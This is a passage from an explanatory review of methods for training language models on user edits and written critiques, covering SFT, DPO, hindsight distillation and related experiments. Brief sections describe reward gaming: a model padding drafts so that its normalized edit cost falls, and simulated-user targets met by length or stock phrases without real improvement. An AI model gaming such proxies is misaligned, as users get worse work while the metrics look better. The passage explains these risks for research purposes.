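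For a single round, their three main theorems bound how many edits each method needs. SFT imitates the edited texts, so the lemma applies to it. As edits accumulate, the bound on its excess cost falls, but not below a floor that depends on 1 − γ and on how far the original model is from ideal. The bound for DPO has no such floor. The number of edits DPO needs depends on whether the logged pairs resemble the pairs the trained model will have to rank, and it rises steeply if training can move the model far from the reference. The cost-based method doesn't need the balance equation. It needs few edits if the reference model already writes near-ideal texts fairly often and the cost follows a simple rule, such as a linear function of a few features.

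All of these are upper limits on the data required. They can suggest which method suits which users, but a method may need less data than its limit.

### An experiment with simulated users

Misra and colleagues then tested SFT, DPO and two ways of combining them on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. They adapted both tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). The articles in each task come from four kinds of source, and the user has different preferences for each kind. For one kind of email, the user wants a structured, respectful text with a professional greeting. The model sees the article but neither its source nor the preferences, so it has to learn from edits what the user wants for each kind of article.

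Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts. Qwen3-32B simulated the user as either a *strong* editor, which applied every hidden preference, or a *weak* editor, which applied a random subset each time. Both would leave the same ideal text unchanged, but the weak editor moves drafts towards it more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller γ. Each kind of editor supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. In the online phase, each method generated 200 more responses for a strong editor, and the researchers repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives the average edit cost per response, where lower is better. Each heading names the editor that supplied the training data.

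| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

The "worst gap" is a method's largest shortfall against the best method in any of the four settings. The bandit's worst gap is 0.159, about twice the 0.08 implied by the averages in the table, probably because the researchers computed the gap for each seed before averaging.

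SFT behaved much as the theory predicts. On summaries, training on thorough edits cut the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, but training on partial edits barely helped (0.93). DPO did better than SFT with weak editors in both tasks. With strong editors, however, it made summaries worse than no training, with a cost of 1.08, and the theory doesn't explain why. A cost above 1 means the editor's version was at least sometimes longer than the draft. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetition out of their responses.

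The *combined loss* adds the two training objectives, with a weight λ on SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

On summaries, the combined loss did far better than either loss alone. On emails with weak editors, it scored 0.49, no better than the untrained model, while DPO did better on the same data, at 0.34. Misra and colleagues chose λ by testing how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits, and they suspect this was a poor guide to how much users would later edit the model's drafts.

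The other combination leaves the choice until the online phase. It keeps three trained policies (SFT, DPO and the combined loss) and uses a *bandit* algorithm, named after slot machines, to decide which of them writes each response. In round t, the bandit picks the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

Here C(π) is the total edit cost of policy π so far, N(π) is the number of times the bandit has used it, and α controls how much the bandit explores. The first term is the policy's average edit cost. The second favors policies that the bandit has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a policy is used more. Exploring means that some users receive drafts from a worse policy. If one policy is always best, deploying only that policy would be better, but developers may not know in advance which one it is.

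In the worst case, the bandit and the combined loss were nearly tied, at 0.159 and 0.161. They stayed close when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the editor in the online phase (0.086 and 0.096). Differences of this size mean little with three seeds. On emails with strong editors, the bandit's average cost was slightly higher than that of each policy it was choosing from, most likely by chance.

Misra and colleagues did not run the cost-based method because it was too difficult to implement, so their experiment tests only two of the three labels. It also used simulated edits instead of human ones. The simulated weak editor is probably more informative than a hurried person, because it picks its preferences at random, so every preference appears somewhere in the data. A real user might fix the same obvious fault every time and never correct the others.

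### Storing preferences as text

Gao and colleagues, who designed the original tasks, did not change the model's weights. Their framework, PRELUDE, uses past edits to infer a written description of the user's preferences and adds it to the prompt. They argue that training a separate model for every user is expensive, that further training might invalidate the results of earlier safety tests, and that users can read and correct a written description.

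Their algorithm for this is called CIPHER. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past contexts, and a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description. The assistant writes its draft with that description in the prompt. If the user edits the draft heavily, the language model infers a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores it with the context. After the edit to Maya's email, the stored entry might be "brief, no pleasantries", and the assistant would use it for the next message to a colleague. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used. Gao and colleagues found that a language model asked to explain why a user made no edits would wrongly conclude that the user had no preferences.

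With GPT-4 as both assistant and user, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing over 200 rounds by almost a third in summarisation, from 48,269 tokens to 32,974, and by 73% in email writing, from 31,103 to 8,391. An assistant that knew the true preferences needed only 6,573 and 1,851 tokens, so CIPHER still had much room to improve. Inferring a single preference for all contexts made summaries worse than learning nothing.

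Gao and colleagues also ran a small human evaluation. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those of the best competing method in 73.3% of cases. Three people then edited a mixed set of 20 outputs to fit preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preferences.

The later experiment by Misra and colleagues shows that training the weights also works on tasks like these. It doesn't show which approach is better, because they didn't include CIPHER in the comparison and used a different simulated user and cost scale.

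### Marking a passage instead of rewriting it

Editing involves finding what is wrong and writing something better. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators did only the first. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long responses and chose reasons from a list. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time from left to right.

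If a response has three disliked passages, this produces a chain of four versions, a⁰ to a³. Each version and the one after it form a preference pair, in which the texts differ by a single repair. The researchers collected 277 chains with 1,303 repairs. They then trained the same model in several ways, and four people made 263 comparisons between the results, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players:

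| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Annotators' choices between two responses | 1465 |
| Original and first repair | 1525 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

Training on the stepwise pairs scored 169 points higher than training on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Most of that gain comes from rewriting the response, since pairing the original with the final rewrite did almost as well and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. SFT on the final rewrites gained nothing by itself, but it served as the starting point for preference training on the repairs, the order that had worked best for Berger and colleagues.

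Highlighting passages and giving reasons took annotators only 9% longer than choosing between two responses (455 seconds per pair instead of 419). The annotators were paid and read carefully, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether ordinary users would mark passages as a more informative alternative to a thumbs-down.

They also found a problem that applies to user edits. DPO sometimes failed badly on the stepwise pairs, as other researchers have reported for nearly identical texts. After the user deletes one sentence from Maya's email, the two versions share 30 tokens, so lowering the probability of the draft can also lower that of the edited text, even while the loss falls. CH-Wang and colleagues compared four losses on separate validation data, and a variant of DPO designed for closely matched pairs did best for all the repair data. As models improve, users should need to make smaller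 edits, so this problem could become more common.

### Facts that the model never saw

A user who adds "in room 204" to an email the model drafted may know the room from a conversation. If the number appears nowhere in the request or the calendar, the model cannot infer it. Training on the edited text then teaches the model to make up plausible room numbers.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied this problem in 30,000 anonymised records from a commercial tool that drafts medical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one *ungrounded* edit, meaning a change that nothing in the model's input supports. The estimate is rough because it rests on few checks. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 and confirmed 80% of them. The true figure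 could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, or higher if the language model missed some cases.

The real edits are not public, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small models drafted summaries of each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. SFT on the edited drafts made the models' summaries more like the clinicians'. For Gemma 3 4B, a score for overlap in medical terms rose from 0.23 to 0.36. But the summaries became less accurate with respect to the patients' records, a decline that similarity scores alone would not have shown. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B.

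To fix this, they filter out parts of an edit instead of discarding the whole note. GPT-5.5 splits each edit into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes with a single purpose, and labels each one. A program then undoes the ungrounded changes and keeps the rest. In Maya's case, it would remove the room number and keep the deletion of the opening sentence. Models trained on the filtered texts kept most of their gains in similarity with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases they judged the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits, but in nine they judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded as the untrained one.

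A stricter filter also removed edits that reflected personal preference, such as a clinician's taste for bullet points. The results were mixed, perhaps because GPT-5.5 agreed with experts only 52% of the time on whether an edit was personal, compared with about 78% on whether it was grounded. The experts also often disagreed with one another about which edits were personal. Jeong and colleagues tested only SFT, but preference pairs should have the same weakness, since they mark the text with the unsupported fact as preferred.

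### Partial repair and anchoring

People also leave errors in the drafts they edit. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A model trained on the checked notes would still learn the remaining errors as correct. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. If the draft to Maya leaves out that the meeting has also moved online, the user may well send it without noticing.

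When users fix only some of the faults in a response, the effect depends on the type of label. SFT treats the remaining faults as part of the target. A preference pair contains them on both sides, so it provides little signal for keeping or removing them. The edit cost rewards faults that users overlook, such as unnoticed omissions, because they do not increase it.

Even attentive users tend to keep a draft's wording, length and structure when they would have written something else from scratch, an effect called *anchoring*. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Physicians who had access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. In the examples, they changed the substance of the drafts but kept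 the pleasantries.

A developer who trained on those replies might conclude that physicians like pleasantries, when the physicians just didn't think they were worth deleting. The model would then write more of them, and users would again leave them in. Anchoring also weakens the assumption behind the contraction lemma, because the chance that a user arrives at the ideal text depends on how close the draft was to it. Developers could check for anchoring by having some users write without a draft and comparing the results with edited texts.

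Edit logs also contain only some of the drafts a model writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they sent. If a clinician ignores a draft and writes a new message, the log may record no edit, even though the draft was worse than many that people corrected.

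### Small changes that matter most

Levenshtein distance counts the tokens an edit changes, regardless of how much the change matters. Changing the meeting time from 2 to 3 gives a distance of 0.025, while deleting the opening pleasantry gives 0.25. A model that minimised this distance would treat the pleasantry as ten times as bad as the mistake that makes Maya miss the meeting. Rearranging paragraphs can produce a large distance even though the content stays the same, while inserting the word "not" changes only one token but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

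Dividing edit distance by the draft's length can also encourage padding. If the user corrects one token in a 40-token draft, the normalized edit distance is 0.025, but the same correction in an 80-token draft gives half that. A model could therefore lower its average by adding harmless sentences that users don't bother to delete, and anchoring makes users more likely to leave them in.

Developers could give factual corrections more weight than changes of style. The labels that Jeong and colleagues use would help, since they separate factual corrections from omissions, condensing and changes in how certain the text sounds. Someone would still have to decide how much more weight to give a corrected time than a deleted pleasantry.

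### Untouched drafts and missing history

A draft that the user sends unchanged may be right, good enough or unread. SFT trains the model to imitate it, and the cost-based method gives it the best possible score. DPO does not use it, which avoids rewarding neglect but also discards approval. Professional translators are supposed to check every sentence, so the 56.7% of Russian drafts they left unchanged were probably acceptable. The same figure for office emails would be much weaker evidence that the drafts were acceptable. Logging whether the user sent the draft and how long it was on the screen would help to separate approval from neglect. Code-editing software can also check whether accepted code is still there later.

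A record of finished work can be even less informative. GitHub found this when it trained a model for next edit suggestions, a feature of its Copilot programming assistant that predicts what a programmer will change next. It started with internal pull requests, sets of code changes submitted for review, because each one contains the code before and after the change. The trained model suggested too few edits. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the programmer was typing, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a language model without this training.

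A pull request shows only the final state of the code, not the intermediate steps, their order or the attempts the programmer abandoned. It also contains almost no cases where the right decision was to change nothing. The model is cautious despite this, because it has seen only finished code and has had no examples of how to help with half-written code.

GitHub replaced the pull requests with recordings of volunteers' editing sessions. Smaller sets of carefully selected edits produced better models than larger, less selective sets, and SFT on this data produced the first model that beat the untrained ones. The model could learn from SFT what a good suggestion looks like but not what makes one bad, so GitHub later added reinforcement learning, with a language model grading the suggestions.

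Early on, some programmers had also complained that the feature made suggestions before they wanted them. GitHub responded by adding more examples in which the correct action was to suggest nothing. Its May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and programmers accepted a 23.2% higher share. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total as before.

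## Turning users' written critiques into training labels

If a user replies "too formal" to the draft for Maya, the log contains no better email to imitate. Developers have to construct a label from those two words, and they have three main ways to do it. The model can rewrite the draft, which gives a preference pair. It can reassess each word of the old draft given the complaint. Or it can make a second attempt and learn to produce that version on the first try. All three rely on a language model to interpret "too formal".

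### Rewriting the draft and pairing the two versions

Jin and colleagues start from follow-up messages in which users retry a task and add feedback. They give Llama 3.1 8B the conversation, the earlier response and the follow-up, and ask it to revise the response. They instruct it not to make the response much longer unless the user asked for that, to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. DPO then uses the revision as y⁺ and the earlier response as y⁻ to train the model to write the better response before the user gives feedback.

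Tastes differ between users, so each pair also includes a *persona*, a list of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond. A language model infers these points from the user's past messages. For the person who writes to Maya, the persona might include "prefers short, informal emails". The DPO loss stays the same except that the persona is added to the context, so the model can learn to write informally for users like this one without doing so for everyone.

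Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's responses in the WildChat logs, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to fit them. A user's complaint may therefore describe a fault in ChatGPT's response that Llama's replacement doesn't have.

### How much the complaints contributed

To test the result, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model simulated each user and compared Llama's new responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each version of Llama won.

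| Training | All requests | First requests | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Rewrites with the feedback | 52.0 | 57.0 | 49.9 |

For the middle row, the model answered each request again without seeing its earlier response or the user's reaction. This alone produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, or about 71%. Users still had some influence on this result, because their complaints determined which requests entered the training data. The wording of the complaints added the other 5.7 points. It helped more with first requests (9.8 points) than with follow-ups (4.0), which is encouraging because the aim is to get the response right before anyone complains.

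On benchmarks without user history, the wording of the feedback hardly mattered. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 20.9% to 34.7% without the feedback and to 35.2% with it. Ten human participants, who each judged 50 responses, preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch. Researchers disagree about whether the content of critiques helps in general, and Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar method.

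Much of the benefit depended on filtering the pairs with a reward model. Jin and colleagues dropped every rewrite that scored lower than the original. They also dropped pairs in which the original response was short or scored very low, or in which the two scores were far apart, because these often come from unclear requests. Without the filters, training gained only 2.5 points on the user evaluation and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 with the filters, but their results tables imply 19.5 (or 22.4 with the persona in the prompt) and 22.1. Filtering made a large difference by either set of figures.

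The filters exclude critiques of short texts. The minimum length for an original response was 1,878, so a complaint about a 40-token email would never reach the training set. The filters also let the reward model's scores override what the user asked for. If the model scores formal emails higher, the filters will tend to reject the less formal rewrites that users requested.

Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the critiques entirely with the reward model. Llama generated 64 responses to each request, the reward model scored them given the user's persona, and the best and worst formed a pair. The model trained on these pairs scored 51.3 on the user evaluation, almost the same as the model trained on user-guided rewrites.

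A second experiment used mathematics, where mistakes are easier to identify. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps, and simulated users who made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" but never gave the correct answer. Training on solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, and two of the four weren't about mathematics. They report no result for rewriting the solutions without the comments, so it is unclear how much the comments helped. Real users would also often point to the wrong step.

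### Comparing the old response with hindsight

A rewrite changes many things the user didn't mention. *Hindsight distillation*, the method of *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoids this by leaving the old response as it is. The model reads the same response twice, once with the original context x and once with the user's next message o added to the prompt as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. The model's probabilities on the second reading are the *hindsight policy*. Each token of the response then receives its own advantage:

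$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token on the first reading, given the tokens before it, and q_i is its probability on the second reading, with the user's reaction in the context. If q_i is lower than p_i, the token gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

One of the paper's examples starts with the request "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model responds "YES, water is wet" and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

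| Token | Original probability | Hindsight probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The comma receives nearly all the penalty, because the model should have stopped there. The words "is" and "wet" receive none, because they follow predictably once the sentence has started. The correct answer, "YES", becomes slightly more probable. A thumbs-down converted to a single negative reward would have penalized all five tokens equally.

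After this update the model is less likely to write a comma after "YES" in this context, even though the user's objection is no longer in the prompt. An equivalent way to describe the training is that the model learns to imitate its own hindsight policy. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

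where y_{<i} stands for the tokens before the i-th, and the bar means that the hindsight policy stays fixed during each update. SDPO stands for *self-distillation policy optimization*. (In machine learning, distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities, and here both are the same model with different prompts.) On average, the two descriptions give the same update.

The paper also shows that, under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole response equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the hindsight policy is Bayesian and treats the user's message as evidence about which response came before it. Taken literally, this assumption would favour the wrong response, because "I said YES or NO only" is a more likely reply to a wordy answer than to a plain "YES". The method instead depends on the model interpreting the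 message as an instruction. The proof therefore supports the method only weakly, and the experiments matter more.

### Results on 14,000 conversations

For the main experiment, the researchers used about 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. These provided about 50,000 combinations of context, response and next message. All the responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, so the data were off-policy for each of the four models trained. The table gives scores before and after training.

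| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

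AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses, IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. Small or less well-trained models seem to get a weaker signal, since the method needs a model that can infer what a complaint implies. Both Olmo models gained less than two points on every test.

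Training Qwen3-4B on the logged responses with SFT lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from imitating them.

They also repeated the experiment on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, most of which nobody had selected for feedback. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and IFEval (to 84.5), but by about half as much, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The advantages for individual tokens suggest why the damage was limited. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, because seeing the unrelated question barely changes how the model would write the email. A method that treated every follow-up as a complaint would have penalised the email.

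### Adapting to one simulated user

The same method can adapt a model to a single person. In one run, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The model updated its weights as the conversation logs came in. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions, in over 95%. This matched or beat the original model when its prompt included the user's preferences.

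In another run, the researchers switched the user's preference from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 interactions, and the model soon changed its style to match. They then gave Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences in sequence, for 500 interactions each, and it kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

These users were unusually easy to learn from. They had instructions to comment briefly and only on their own preferences, so nearly every message contained usable feedback. In the summarisation runs, Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual correctness. The experiments show that the method can learn a style quickly from clear comments, but not whether the summaries stayed accurate.

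Learning several kinds of task in a row is harder. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with SDPO on mathematics, then science, tool use and coding, and compared it with one trained with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that judges each response against others to the same prompt. SDPO learned faster at first and reached 56.4% on competition mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics and 9.9% in tool use, while the GRPO model finished above the original model in every category.

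The worst results came from a variant in which the teacher (the model that supplies the hindsight probabilities) moved 5% of the way towards the current model at each step. Its performance collapsed to near zero after the third task, probably because errors copied into the teacher came back as training targets for every token. In the user-conversation experiments, the teacher is the current model itself, so it changes with every update. Those runs didn't collapse, but they were short and mostly concerned style. Wang and colleagues got better results when they refreshed the teacher every ten steps and froze it in between, and this precaution would also be easy to apply to user feedback.

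### Learning to produce the second attempt first

In an ordinary conversation, the model responds to "too formal" with a second draft. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train the model to write that second draft before it has received the critique. One round goes as follows:

1. The model makes a first attempt y₀ at the prompt x₀ and receives a critique c₀.
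2. It makes a second attempt y₁ with the prompt, the first attempt and the critique in view.
3. A checker or judge gives both attempts a reward.
4. Training raises or lowers the probability of y₁ given x₀ alone, depending on its advantage.

For N pairs of attempts at the same prompt, the advantage of the i-th second attempt is

$$A_i = s_i - \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_N}{N}$$

where s_i is the reward for that second attempt and f_1 to f_N are the rewards for the first attempts. The average is over first attempts for a practical reason. Suppose that 2 of 8 first attempts are correct and, after the critiques, all 8 second attempts are. Compared with the average second attempt, each one has an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from its success. Compared with the average first attempt, each has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The signal disappears only when the model no longer needs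 the critique.

In principle, training should also correct for the model having written y₁ with the critique's help. The exact correction multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is unstable for long texts. For a 500-token response, it is 0.007 if each token is 1% less probable without the critique and 145 if each is 1% more probable. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the correction out, although this introduces some bias.

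### Learning to predict the critique

Song and colleagues also tried using the critique itself as the target text. Given the prompt and its own attempt, the model learns to predict what the critic wrote, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

They add this critique-prediction loss to the usual reinforcement learning objective. Learning to predict "too formal" could make the model's next email less formal because the same weights produce both texts, although the loss doesn't directly change the probability of the email. Predicting critiques also helps when success is rare. A model that solves one puzzle in a thousand gets almost no information from rewards, but a critique can explain each of the 999 failures.

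In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B did the tasks and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. All scores are for first attempts, without a critique. The first five rows are accuracies in percent and the last two are ratings out of ten.

| Task | No training | Rewards only | Second attempts | Predicted critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
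| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both uses of the critique did better than rewards alone on every task. The gains were largest on puzzles, where the training and test problems were similar, and much smaller in mathematics. Showing the model critiques during training and rewarding both attempts was usually not enough. On Knights and Knaves, the model then scored 35.2%, slightly less than without critiques in training, because it had learned to use critiques but not to solve problems without them. Training on second attempts worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

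None of the critics were users. Qwen3-235B is about 30 times the size of the model it criticised, and it produced a critique of every failed attempt. The method also needs a reward that measures whether the second attempt is better. A program can check the answer to a puzzle, but for an email to Maya, developers would need a reward model or some sign of the user's approval. Predicting critiques is easier to apply to real users, since chat logs already contain their replies.

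### Using a vote and a hint together

Most replies contain less guidance than Qwen's critiques. "That worked" shows approval but gives the model nothing to change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes up to two labels from each reply. A judge model reads the assistant's response and what the user did next, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. For "too formal", the vote would be −1 and the hint might be "use a casual tone". The hint then replaces the user's message in hindsight distillation, and a single update combines the distillation signal with the reward.

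Two safeguards limit the damage from bad hints. The system chooses, from several candidate hints, the one that changes the model's most probable next tokens the least. It also caps the difference in each token's log-probability between the two readings. The cap was 1 in the personal-assistant experiments, so the comma in the "YES or NO" example would count as −1 instead of −3.

Wang and colleagues simulated three users working on school math problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the opening request. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the model's first response satisfied the user three times in a row, and averaged the results over five runs.

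| Training signal | One model for all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Vote and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Vote only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| No training, stored memories (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The combination needed the fewest sessions, although with separate models it was no faster than storing memories as text. In a test with a larger model, choosing the hints at random instead of carefully raised the average from about 12.5 sessions to 16.1, which was no better than using votes alone.

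Grading met the target for detail if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments met the target for friendliness if they contained phrases like "well done!". A model could meet both targets without grading better or being more encouraging.

### When the model misreads the critique

A model has to interpret each critique, and any misinterpretation enters the training data as if it were the user's feedback. If the model interprets "too formal" as "add an exclamation mark", the rewrite, the hindsight probabilities and the hint will all contain the same error. The user might correct the error in the next message, but most of the methods above handle each reply separately.

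Such errors are common when models diagnose their own work. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that roughly a third of the hints its models wrote about their own failed attempts were wrong or empty. Those models were using software tools, and a tool's error message is often clearer than a user's complaint.

Politeness causes another kind of misreading. Kongsilp trained a small separate model to decide from a simulated shopper's reply whether an attempt had succeeded. An early version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with more than 90% confidence. The next version misread only 2.9% of negative replies as positive when tested on replies it hadn't seen. Yet it still labeled polite resignation as success, and three of the five assistants trained on its labels collapsed after the first night of training. A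 third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five assistants trained on its labels stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes.

A correctly interpreted reply can still produce a wrong label if the user doesn't know whether the agent succeeded. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had changed their booking or account. The reader interpreted their replies correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Developers who can check the outcome independently, for example in a database, should do so before training on a customer's thanks.

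### When the user wants something new

People often discover what they want by reading a draft. A user may ask for a friendly email, read it, and then decide to send a formal version to the whole department. A dissatisfied user would send the same follow-up, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone". All three methods would teach the model to write formally in response to the original request, even though the first draft was what the user had asked for.

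Published examples show how easily this happens. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, that request for a formal rewrite gives large negative advantages to "Quick", "Hey" and "Just", and the researchers expect the model to write more formal work emails in future. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks about the cultural significance of hoods in a fictional world, then how different social classes there see them. Their classifier counts the second question as feedback on the first answer. A rewrite would add social classes to the first answer, and DPO would then treat their absence as a fault. In another example, a user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay complained, "i said 2000 + word".

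*Different Feedback, Different Updates* compares each part of a user's reply with the original request to separate real faults from new wishes. A part is a *Fix* if every fully correct response to that request would have satisfied it, such as a correction to a meeting time. It is a *Spec* if only some correct responses would have satisfied it, such as a preference for an informal email over a formal one. Anything else, including a new request, a contradiction or an unclear remark, is *Null*, and the model learns nothing from it.

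The method, called SLIFT, then trains two adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen model. The first learns the Fixes through hindsight distillation, which changes the default response. The second takes the request and that response as input and determines whether a refinement is still missing. If so, it writes an instruction, and the first adapter revises the response. In Maya's case, the correct time would become part of the default, while the informal tone would apply only when the second adapter wrote an instruction for it.

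Using Qwen3-8B, the researchers classified 19.4% of the parts of real users' feedback as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. The feedback came from a dataset by Peng and colleagues, who had already removed neutral replies. By this count, only about a fifth of users' feedback should change how the model responds to everyone.

Keeping the parts separate improved results. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 and Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 53.2, while SDPO on whole replies left them at 49.6 and 48.7. When the researchers sent both Fixes and Specs through the first adapter, Ministral scored 51.1 instead of 53.2. Gains from real feedback were smaller, at about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval for Ministral. One reason may be that only 50.4% of the real tasks came with feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough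 to act on, compared with 97.0% of the simulated ones.

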